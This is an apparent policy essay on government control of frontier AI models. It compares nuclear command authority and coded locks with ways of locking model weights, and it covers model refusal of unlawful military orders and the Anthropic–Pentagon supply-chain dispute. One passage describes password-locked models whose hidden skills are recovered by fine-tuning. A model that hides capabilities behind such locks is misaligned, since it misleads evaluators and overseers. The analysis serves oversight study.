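Speed is the main argument for leaving these decisions to the executive. A popular model can reach millions of people in days, while an ordinary federal rule takes months to issue. If someone shows that a model will help people attack power stations, officials need to be able to act within a day. The Center for American Progress, a harsh critic of the administration's conduct, concedes that the administration's action over Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

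But officials who act within a day may not have time to check whether they should. CEPA objects that within 24 hours of a company's complaint, they disabled a model the government had already reviewed. If Anthropic's later tests are right, a few hours of testing two or three older models would have shown that the Amazon technique added little. Officials could not have known that on the first evening, so a pause of a few days is easy to defend, but the need to act quickly is a weaker defense of the two and a half weeks that followed.

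Officials may also have secret information, for example that a foreign intelligence service is already probing a model, or that a water company has not repaired a flaw the model could find. If the benchmark were published, attackers could learn which skills to look for, and a developer could train its model to score just below the threshold.

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts the need for review and points to export rules as a precedent. For decades, those rules have specified the encryption key length or computer speed that required a licence, while the government kept its own assessment methods secret. She suggests a public screen for AI, based on computing power or capability, with the detailed tests kept classified. Cyber skill is harder to express in one number than key length, so her screen would catch some harmless models, but their developers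 would at least know to expect a review.

At the time of the GPT-5.6 request, companies did not know what officials wanted. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) complained on 26 June that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", including the administration. A company in that position may build better safeguards, or it may delay its releases, as Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute warned in a post quoted by Tom's Hardware. The August framework may have answered some of these questions for the companies invited to take part, but it did not help start-ups that were not invited.

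There is also no clear way to appeal. The June order gives developers no rights, and a telephone call leaves no written decision to challenge. Export controls at least produce a document, but Congress exempted them from the statute that companies usually use to sue agencies. A challenger has to argue instead that officials exceeded their legal powers or violated the Constitution. The government can also end a case by lifting the restriction, as Legion LegalTech's suit shows.

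When officials have discretion over access, unequal treatment is hard to detect. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over limits on military use when the Commerce Department's letter arrived, and critics suspected a connection. When Trump signed the June order, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute had warned that officials could use their say over trusted partners against companies in conflict with the administration. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical president who names his own party's national committee a trusted partner before an election but excludes the rival party's committee.

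The treatment of OpenAI is some evidence against the suspicion, because officials restricted its model too, even though the company had a good relationship with the Pentagon. Anthropic received a formal ban and OpenAI a request. The difference could be because Fable 5 was already on the market and GPT-5.6 was not, or because officials were harsher with a company they disliked. Without published criteria for comparing the two cases, outsiders cannot rule out either explanation.

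Several critics want to keep the emergency power but limit it. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the government resorts to emergency controls or private pressure because it lacks proportionate remedies. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily if he discloses the action, courts can review it and, perhaps, Congress can overturn it. This would still let the government act nearly as fast. Courts could review even decisions based on secret evidence, because federal judges can read classified material in private. But judges tend to defer to officials on national security, so a company might get a hearing and still lose nearly every time.

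## Command authority: who may order a system's use, and the locks that enforce it

Command authority is the legal power to order a system's use, and the line of people through whom the order passes. Someone may have permission to use a system, or the technical ability to make it work, without having the right to order what it does. Around 1960 the decision to start a nuclear war officially belonged to the American president, but some generals had the means to start one without him. General Horace Wade, who served under Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, later recalled worrying that Power controlled so many weapons and could, under certain conditions, launch the force.

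### The president and the crews

On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, President Truman told the army to drop no more atomic bombs without his approval. A 1948 policy paper confirmed that the decision to use them was the president's. No statute requires the president to consult Congress or get the defence secretary's agreement. To order a strike, the president identifies himself to the Pentagon's command centre with a code printed on a card and picks from plans the military has prepared. The centre then sends a short coded message to the crews.

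Once a launch order arrives, the two-person rule applies. In a launch centre for land-based Minuteman missiles, two officers compare the code in the message with one in a sealed envelope. The envelope is kept in a safe with two locks, so neither officer can open it alone. If the codes match, the officers turn their keys at the same moment, and a crew in another launch centre must do the same. On a missile submarine, the captain and the executive officer must both agree that an order is valid. The combination of the safe that holds one of the keys arrives with the order, so nobody aboard knows it beforehand.

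The rule protects against a crew member who goes mad or takes a bribe, but not against a bad order from the president, because crews check where the order came from, not whether it is wise. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training to command a Minuteman crew, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course and later discharged him.

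### Coded locks

A permissive action link is a coded lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from being armed without a code from higher authority. Engineers at the Sandia laboratory in New Mexico had prototypes by 1960, when Congress was starting to worry about American warheads in Europe. Allied troops stood close to the warheads, and American officials feared that a coup in Turkey or a Soviet advance into West Germany could put some of the weapons in the wrong hands. The armed forces resisted the locks because a fault might disable a warhead in a crisis and because they would lose some independence. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for the American weapons in Europe.

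The earliest locks on nuclear weapons were combination locks with three or four digits. For later models, soldiers entered the code through a portable device. Newer designs take six- or twelve-digit codes, block further attempts after a few wrong ones, and in some cases disable the weapon. Parts of the lock are deep inside the warhead, so a thief who tries to cut them out will probably ruin the bomb, although he could still recover the plutonium.

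The locks spread slowly. In 1974 the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, found that many short-range weapons still had none, and the navy did not finish fitting them to its weapons until about 1997. Britain relied on discipline instead. According to a 2007 BBC investigation, its missile submarines need no code from London to fire.

Ukraine's experience after the Soviet Union broke up suggests that such controls can work. The country had the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal on its soil, but Moscow kept the codes and the command network. Ukraine could guard the missiles but not fire them, and in 1994 it agreed to give them up. Its engineers had built some of the missiles, though, and might eventually have bypassed the locks.

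How well a lock works also depends on how people handle its code. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who became a scholar of nuclear command, said that Strategic Air Command feared the codes might not reach crews in a war and so set them all to 00000000. He said crews had to confirm the zeros as part of their launch checklist until 1977. The Air Force later told the House Armed Services Committee that a code of eight zeros had never been used to enable a Minuteman missile. Both statements could be literally true, because nobody has ever fired a Minuteman in war, but the Air Force clearly meant to reject Blair's claim. The Air Force had the records but also a reason to protect its reputation, and the public evidence does not settle the dispute.

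### Authority given in advance

From the mid-1950s, Eisenhower secretly authorised some commanders to use nuclear weapons without his order, although Americans were long told that only the president could order their use. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) traces the arrangement. The first authorisations covered air defence over American territory. In May 1957 Eisenhower signed a broader one, which officials spent more than two years turning into instructions.

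A commander could use nuclear weapons if the enemy attacked the United States or a major American force and there was no time, or no way, to reach the president. The authority lasted only until contact resumed. The instructions excluded minor clashes but did not require the enemy to have used nuclear weapons first. If Soviet tanks had overwhelmed American troops in West Germany, the commander in Europe could have answered with atomic bombs. A February 1957 draft, listed in an online document collection as President and the Bomb's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons*, limited any use to necessary military targets and required an immediate report to the president.

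Eisenhower repeatedly tightened the wording so that nobody would assume the authority by accident. He wanted only six or seven commanders to read the instructions, and he wanted them to certify that they had shown them to no one else. But Daniel Ellsberg, who studied nuclear command in the Pacific as a consultant, wrote in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) that Admiral Harry Felt, the commander there, had passed the authority to his subordinates. Communications between Hawaii and Washington failed for part of almost every day, so by this account the emergency condition was often met in peacetime.

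President Johnson approved a similar set of instructions in March 1964. That September he told a crowd in Detroit that no president could give up responsibility for the decision to use nuclear weapons. He was running against Barry Goldwater, who wanted to give NATO's commander more freedom to use them. Gerald Miller, a retired vice admiral, told Congress in 1976 that he seriously doubted Eisenhower had delegated such authority, although he confirmed a later delegation to the air defence command.

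The historian David Rosenberg mentioned Eisenhower's instructions in print in 1983. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) made public the documents that officially confirmed them, and most of the text followed in 2001. Nobody outside government knows how much of the practice survives. Unnamed sources told reporters in 1998 that some elements did, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*. A State Department advisory board wrote in 2016 that no such delegation existed, except possibly for when leaders cannot be reached, which is the case Eisenhower's instructions covered.

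Advance delegation makes it harder for an enemy to prevent retaliation by killing the president, but it also makes a confused commander more likely to fire by mistake. Ellsberg found it paradoxical to keep the delegation secret, because an enemy who does not know about it cannot be deterred by it.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter in response to the same fear, and it went on duty in 1985. The fullest account is David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), which draws on Valery Yarynich, an officer who had worked on the system. In a crisis the leadership would switch it on, giving conditional permission to a small crew in a deep bunker. If the crew then lost contact with the high command and sensors indicated that nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil, they were to launch rockets that would fly over the country and radio firing orders to the surviving missiles.

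Sources disagree on whether the crew was always necessary. Yarynich maintained that it was, and Hoffman reports that Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version but rejected it. In the early 1990s a Pentagon contractor interviewed retired officers and designers, who gave conflicting accounts. Some described sensors that could trigger the rockets without a human decision. Yarynich's account is detailed and comes from inside the programme, but no outsider has examined the equipment. A Russian commander said in 2011 that the system was still in service.

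Yarynich defended Perimeter as a restraint. Leaders who trusted it could wait when a warning was doubtful, because they knew retaliation would follow even if they died. That advantage depended on the sensors and the crew making no mistakes during a nuclear attack.

### Always and never

Peter Feaver's *Guarding the guardians* calls the underlying problem the "always/never" dilemma. A nuclear weapon must always work when the proper authority orders its use, and must never work otherwise. Safeguards for one requirement tend to weaken the other. For example, a coded lock that keeps a rogue officer from using a weapon also stops a loyal officer who has been ordered to use it but hasn't received the code.

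To illustrate the trade-off, suppose that each officer has a 0.1 per cent chance of trying to launch without orders and a 2 per cent chance of failing to act on a valid order, independently of the others.

| Who has to act | Chance of a launch without orders | Chance that a valid order fails |
|---|---|---|
| One officer | 0.1% | 2% |
| Both of two officers | 0.0001% | 4% |
| Either of two officers | 0.2% | 0.04% |

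Requiring two officers to act together makes an unauthorised launch a thousand times less likely, but doubles the chance that an authorised launch will fail. Designers can recover some reliability with spare crews. Each Minuteman squadron has five launch centres, and any two of them can fire its missiles. Spare crews do not help, however, if the code never leaves Washington or if two officers conspire.

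Governments have tended to prioritise preventing unauthorised use in peacetime and ensuring that weapons can be used when ordered as war approaches. If Blair was right about the code of zeros, it shows the danger of permanently prioritising readiness, because the lock remained in place but no longer stopped anyone.

### The rules on AI and nuclear decisions

The main American law on AI and nuclear command is Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025, which President Biden signed in December 2024. The text, in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, is a statement of policy with no penalty and no outright ban. Under it, AI "should not compromise" nuclear safeguards, including the checks on whether an order is genuine and the principle that carrying out a president's decision takes "positive human actions". It also supports the use of AI in early warning and planning, so software could shape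 what a president believes about an attack even if people still carried out the launch order. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, by Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, calls it the country's first such policy. But the Pentagon's 2022 nuclear review had already promised human involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decision, a broader commitment than the statute's because it includes "informing".

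On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they set up no way to check compliance. In September 2026, Representative Ted Lieu and Senator Ed Markey asked President Trump to get Xi to commit to the American principle of human control, according to National Herald's *US lawmakers want Trump to seek China’s pledge on human control*. They wrote that the United States "already requires" human involvement, which is stronger than the wording of Section 1638.

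After Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". China's state news agency reported only that Xi had urged the two countries to keep AI under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Bessent's version covers more than nuclear weapons, but he did not define a major action, and by late November neither government had explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

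Congress may go further. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The draft would not ban using AI to choose nuclear targets, but a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that the full Senate had not taken up the draft by mid-November, when committee staff were negotiating a compromise with the House. The bill expires if Congress does not pass a final version by 3 January 2027.

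A ban on machine decisions is useful only to the extent that the human in charge can exercise judgment. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Military Times, 2026) reports that Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher, told a congressional hearing in September that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". A president with six minutes to judge a warning assembled by software could follow every rule above and still have no way to question the warning.

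### A coded lock for a model

The closest equivalent of a permissive action link would be to encrypt the model's weights and have a higher headquarters, rather than the developer, hold the key. A thief who took the encrypted file without the key would have nothing useful, whereas a stolen warhead would still contain plutonium.

This protection weakens once someone starts the model, because ordinary chips need readable weights to do their calculations. Specialised hardware can hide the weights from the machine's operators, but it has had flaws. Anyone who copies the readable weights gets a model with no lock, whereas a stolen warhead keeps its lock.

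Developers could instead train the lock into the weights, so that the model shows a dangerous skill only when the user types a password. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) found that further training on a few good examples was often enough to recover the hidden skill without the password. Such a lock would therefore hinder a careless user more than a foreign laboratory that could retrain the model.

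A lock could also be built into chips, so that they refuse to run a model unless they receive a fresh authorisation at intervals. Congress is considering something weaker. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that leaders have agreed to attach several chip measures to the defence bill, and Senator Elizabeth Warren says one aim is to tag exported chips to show which country they go to. A tag could help officials find a diverted chip, but it would not stop the chip from running a stolen model. Even a lock would not stop a thief who could run the model on chips without one.

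An army could also lock the systems the model is connected to rather than the model itself. The model might propose a strike, but the software that passes orders to a missile battery would require a code from two officers. A stolen copy could not fire the battery, because the thief would not have the connection. This works well for conventional weapons, but it offers much less protection when the model is dangerous because it can find flaws in foreign networks, since a thief can connect that model to his own tools.

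A president can approve every nuclear strike because there have been none since 1945, but an army may use a model thousands of times a day. Senior officers who held the codes to unlock a model would have to reserve them for a short list of actions and delegate approval of the rest. A system that defends a network against attacks lasting seconds could not wait for a code, so its commander would have to authorise it in advance, as Eisenhower did with some uses of nuclear weapons. If the codes caused delays, tired staff might store them on the same machine as the model, which would defeat the lock, as setting the Minuteman launch codes to eight zeros reportedly did.

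Proposals for AI have focused on stopping systems rather than unlocking them. OpenAI has backed a legal requirement for "effective shutdown controls", while Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, has called technical kill switches redundant, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A shutdown control lets a system run until someone intervenes, whereas a permissive action link keeps a weapon locked until someone sends the code. If communications fail, the AI system therefore keeps running, while the weapon stays locked.

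### An unlawful order from an authorised user

Locks keep unauthorized people out of a system, but they do not stop an authorized user from misusing it. Suppose a colonel in an occupied town logs in to a model that can search telephone records and send targets to a drone unit. He tells it to find every male relative of a known bomb-maker and pass on their locations for immediate attack, whatever they have done. His password is valid, he has the necessary clearance, and the drones are under his command.

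American service members must obey lawful orders, and military courts presume that an order is lawful. That presumption does not protect someone who carries out an order that a person of ordinary sense would know to be criminal. Lieutenant William Calley argued that he was following orders when he killed villagers at My Lai in Vietnam in 1968, but a court-martial convicted him of murder. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, landed between the soldiers and some of the villagers and then reported the killings. The colonel's model replaces some of the people who might have acted as Thompson did.

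O'Keefe and colleagues, in *Law-Following AI* (2025), argue that AI agents should be designed to refuse illegal instructions, particularly when they work for governments. They worry about agents that are loyal to their users and indifferent to the law. Large crimes have usually required many people's cooperation, so a leader who can replace reluctant subordinates with obedient software has fewer people to persuade. An agent designed to refuse also wouldn't risk a career by doing so, as a human subordinate might.

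Those who want the model to obey can answer that it may lack the information to judge an order. A strike on a hospital looks criminal, but a hospital can lose its legal protection if soldiers fire from it, and the evidence may be in a classified compartment that the model cannot read. An enemy who learned what triggers a refusal could stage it. Responsibility is also clearer if the officer who gives an order answers for it, and an army cannot make plans that depend on a tool that may stop during a battle. Whoever trained the model to refuse would gain some influence over operations from outside the chain of command.

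Even a good model would make many mistakes. Suppose that 10 orders in 100,000 are unlawful, and that the model refuses 95 per cent of those but also mistakenly refuses 1 per cent of the lawful ones. It would refuse nine or ten unlawful orders and about 1,000 lawful ones. Mistaken refusals would waste time and annoy people in an office, but in air defence they could lead to the loss of a ship. A model that refused only flagrantly unlawful orders, such as the colonel's, would make fewer mistakes, but it would let through many orders that a careful lawyer would stop.

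As a compromise, the model could pause the order and report it to a military lawyer or a second officer, who would approve or cancel it under their own name. This resembles the two-person rule, except that the second person would judge whether the order was lawful as well as whether it was genuine. The Senate draft would require systems to comply with the law of armed conflict and to keep records of how they selected targets, which would help the reviewer. It does not specify what a system should do when its operator breaks that law.

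The reviewer might be the colonel's accomplice, or might approve hundreds of alerts a day without reading them, and there may be no time to ask anyone. Reporting to somebody outside the chain of command would protect better against a conspiracy, but it could expose secrets, and a false alarm could ruin an innocent officer. For most staff work and planned strikes, these problems are smaller than the danger of the model obeying silently, so pausing for review is the better default. The model should refuse a flagrantly improper order outright. A system that shoots down incoming missiles cannot pause, so people have to set its limits before switching it on.

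None of these arrangements deals well with an unlawful order from the top of the chain of command. In November 2017 Robert Kehler, a retired general who had led the American nuclear forces, told a Senate committee that officers could refuse an illegal order to launch. When a senator asked what would happen next, he said he did not know. The president would probably at least have to find another general. If an AI model refused, an official who controlled its weights could order engineers to retrain it to comply.

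## Supplier restrictions: whether a company may limit military use

A supplier restriction is a limit that a company places, by contract or by design, on what a customer such as an army may do with its model. If a contract forbids the navy to use a model for choosing targets, the navy can still do so and risk a lawsuit, but if the developer has trained the model to refuse such requests, the navy has to find a way around the refusal. In 2026 a dispute over two contractual limits led the Pentagon to treat Anthropic, one of its main AI suppliers, as a danger to national security.

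### Two conditions and a deadline

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out this history in its August 2026 ruling. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than those for the public, and allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. They always prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these terms. The department did not treat the terms as a danger at the time, and while they were in force it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

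In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Defense Department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's chatbot platform. The department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and let it and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every department contract for AI services.

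Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, exchanged drafts from December to March. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it preferred one. He also argued his case publicly in a long essay in January and a newspaper interview in February. Michael later complained that Anthropic's leaders had said at a meeting on 4 December that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to either limit. The judge found no evidence that the company had sought any other say over operations.

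Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, the department would either designate the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply the model without restrictions.

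Amodei refused on the Thursday. He said that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but that some uses were "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do". The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. He accused the company of trying to make the military "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". A little over an hour later, Hegseth wrote that Anthropic wanted "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He also barred every company that does business with the military from any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

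The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next morning Michael sent Amodei new contract language with the comment "I think we are very close here", but they never signed.

### Two statutes, two courts

A supply-chain risk designation can bar a supplier's products from military work. Hegseth designated Anthropic under two statutes at once. Congress passed the older one in 2010 because it feared that foreign suppliers might hide malicious code in military computers. The newer one, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, has a broader definition. Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court on 9 March.

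| | 2010 statute (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | 2018 statute (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a system |
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
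| First ruling | 26 March: designation blocked | 8 April: designation left in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation upheld, 2–1 |

In April, the Washington judges weighed what they called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having a court manage military AI during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. The United States had gone to war with Iran within days of the break with Anthropic.

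Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, found in August that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had not let the company answer the accusation first. She also found that a supplier who argues openly about contract terms is not an adversary planning sabotage. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of a war. It now argued that the company might "surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance" of delivering a new version. Lin replied that the department tests each version before using it, and that the government conceded Claude was no riskier than any other opaque model.

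The department had also broken its own procedure. Its regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract. The department did not tell Congress what milder measures it had considered. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to order contractors to stop all dealings with Anthropic. But Lin wrote that the department was free to choose its suppliers, and she rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

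The appeals court reached the opposite result on much the same record. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth had broken no limit on his authority, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The majority took "otherwise manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", so the company's motive was irrelevant. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains the majority's view that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations even if the company never touched the model again. The majority found that the department had skipped procedures the statute requires, but considered the error harmless. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the 2018 statute also requires malice, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion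 Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

The majority's evidence was thin. Steptoe reports that the court relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency, and on a claim that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation. The San Francisco record probably describes the same events. The researchers worked for the Centers for Disease Control and were using the public version of Claude, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. The claim about the operation appears to come from a conversation in which an unnamed Anthropic executive questioned a use of Claude to a software contractor. Amodei told the department before the designation that the company had no objection. But the court asked only whether Hegseth's fear was reasonable, and it resolved doubts in the government's favour because the case concerned national security.

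The majority's reading of the statute would also give officials power over many other suppliers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a logistics firm would become a supply-chain risk by refusing to send its staff into a war zone without protection, or whether a cloud company would become one by threatening to cut off a customer who did not pay. A later court could limit the ruling to suppliers who can affect how a military system behaves, but the ruling would still cover most software companies.

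The courts also disagreed about why the government acted. The appeals court saw "no causal connection" between Anthropic's speech and the designation, which it attributed to the failed negotiations. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without penalty, which supports that view. But Hegseth attacked the company's "arrogance" and "rhetoric" in his post, and Michael's memorandum listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the company had become a greater risk. Most likely, Anthropic's refusal started the dispute and the publicity made the punishment harsher.

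### The position in December 2026

The designation under the 2018 statute remains in force. A permanent injunction blocks the designation under the 2010 statute, Hegseth's boycott and most of the civilian agencies' bans. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November. That day, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would rehear the case, because it had overturned rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. No later decision has been found.

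The effect on contractors depends on their contracts. Mondaq advises that they need not remove Anthropic's products until a contracting officer tells them to in writing, but National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* recommends treating the order as an active requirement anyway. After such an instruction, a shipbuilder might have to stop using Claude to write software for a destroyer but could perhaps keep it for payroll, since the restriction covers work done in performing the contract.

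The government has not acted consistently on its own finding. The Pentagon used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report relayed by Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The NSA, part of the same department, continued an "experimental" use of Anthropic's Mythos. Michael told CNBC in May that Mythos was "a separate national security moment" because it was good at finding flaws. In July the Air Force ordered its contractors to remove Anthropic products, then suspended the order within a month. The NSA's use of Mythos is hard to reconcile with Michael's description of Anthropic as an unacceptable threat. It does not prove that the designation was insincere, however, because a model on trial in a separate laboratory is less dangerous than one inside a weapons system.

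The designation has not ruined the company either. Anthropic had warned that the government's measures together could cost it billions of dollars in 2026, but it went public on 19 November at a valuation of almost $2 trillion. Lin's injunction had blocked the boycott, the most damaging of those measures, since March.

### What OpenAI and Google accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks within hours of the break with Anthropic. It claimed that the agreement ruled out using its system for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or to make high-stakes automated decisions such as social scoring. But the contract language it published allows the department to use the system for all lawful purposes, and the clause on weapons applies only where law, regulation or department policy already requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added wording against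 intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance that uses personal data bought from companies.

OpenAI argues that its arrangement is safer than Anthropic's because it does not rely on contract terms alone. It says it runs the model from the cloud rather than delivering it for use on weapons, controls its own safety filters, and has cleared engineers involved. It also says the contract holds the government to current laws and policies even if they are later relaxed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whose company had just lost the business to OpenAI, dismissed the safety layer as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. Outsiders cannot check either company's account because the government has withheld much of the contract.

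Google's terms are known only from press reports. The Information reported in April 2026 that Google had agreed to allow use of its system for "any lawful government purpose" on classified networks. By that account, the contract states that the system is not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. It also gives Google no veto over lawful operations and requires the company to help adjust its safety filters at the government's request.

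On paper, all three companies object to the same two uses. Anthropic wanted to prohibit them even where the law allowed them. Google apparently accepted a statement of intent that it cannot enforce. OpenAI accepted a standard drawn mostly from existing law but kept some technical controls of its own. If OpenAI controls its filters, it has more practical power to stop a use than Anthropic had after delivering its model. The Pentagon nevertheless treated Anthropic as the company that wanted a veto.

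### Would a missile maker set conditions?

Defenders of the Pentagon's position often compare an AI model to a missile. Elected leaders decide when the country uses force, and a missile's manufacturer does not tell them where to fire it. These defenders argue that an AI company likewise should not tell them how to use its model.

Anthropic accepts that elected leaders decide on the use of force. But a president's authority to order a strike does not oblige a company to sell him the means on his terms. Congress, which is also elected, wrote the rules on how the military buys equipment and excludes suppliers. The term "any lawful use" also lets the executive's own lawyers decide first, and often in secret, what the law allows. The appeal to democracy is strong against a company that interferes with an operation in progress, but much weaker against one that states its conditions before anyone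 signs a contract.

Missile makers do not choose targets, but they do state the temperatures and ranges outside which a crew cannot rely on the missile. The government also commissions missiles, pays for much of their development and controls who else may buy them. A general-purpose model is closer to a drug or a communications network, whose suppliers have restricted lawful government uses. In 2011 the Danish drug company Lundbeck changed its distribution system to keep American prisons from using its sedative in executions. Elon Musk has said that in 2022 he refused a Ukrainian request to extend his Starlink satellite network to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. The following year the Pentagon signed a contract for Starlink service in Ukraine, which gave it a formal say over a service that Kyiv had depended on.

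Starlink also shows that a supplier keeps more control when it runs a service than when it hands over a product. A navy can fire missiles it has bought even after the manufacturer has gone bankrupt. An AI supplier that delivers a fixed copy can sue over misuse but cannot prevent it, and it regains influence only when the buyer wants a newer version. A supplier that runs the model on its own servers can block a request or close the account during a battle.

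Anthropic delivered Claude Gov in fixed copies, so the missile comparison fits it better than it fits a cloud service. But this weakens the Pentagon's case, because a supplier that cannot interfere after delivery has no veto over operations. The Pentagon's better argument is that a model, unlike a missile, might refuse a lawful order because of how its developer trained it, and testers might not have tried that order. Officials have good reason to demand evidence about this from a supplier, but they would have to demand it from OpenAI and Google as well, since every developer trains its model to refuse some things.

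Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, and asked, "who's in the supply chain for the Department of War besides weapons developers?" The two limits in the court record are much narrower. He may have meant Anthropic's ordinary commercial terms, which restrict weapons work and would bind a missile company's engineers if they used the public version of Claude. That would be a practical problem for the engineers, but the department could solve it by negotiating separate terms for contractors or telling them to use another model.

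Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the Pentagon but accepts that a company may criticise the government and "decline its business". He objects to a vendor that becomes essential and then "reserves control over lawful military uses". The department can address that worry without a designation by buying from several suppliers and putting its own terms in the contract. The comparison with a missile maker supports that policy, but it does not support punishing a company that rejects the terms.

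### What a developer knows, and what the law leaves out

Anthropic gives two reasons why a developer should be able to set limits. One is that the developer knows its own product. In an email of 15 January, Amodei told Michael that the proposed limits came from understanding the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", not from second-guessing the department's operations. A developer has seen its model fail in thousands of tests, and a buyer who ignores the developer's warning about autonomous weapons takes a serious risk.

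A developer knows how its model behaves but not the conditions on the battlefield. Suppose the navy wants Claude to control guns that shoot down small drones approaching a ship. Anthropic would know how often Claude misreads an unusual image. The navy would know what the radar shows, how many fishing boats are nearby, and how many sailors would die if firing had to wait for a human. Neither can judge the risk alone. If they still disagree after sharing what they know, the model's unreliability justifies joint testing and a limit on its use until it passes, but not a permanent ban chosen by the supplier. Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was about what current models can do, so it might have agreed to such a limit.

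Concerns about reliability explain much less of Anthropic's objection to surveillance. The company did warn that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, but the greater fear is that the model would be effective at surveillance. For this objection, Anthropic relies on its other reason, that AI changes what surveillance can do "in ways that existing law was not written to address".

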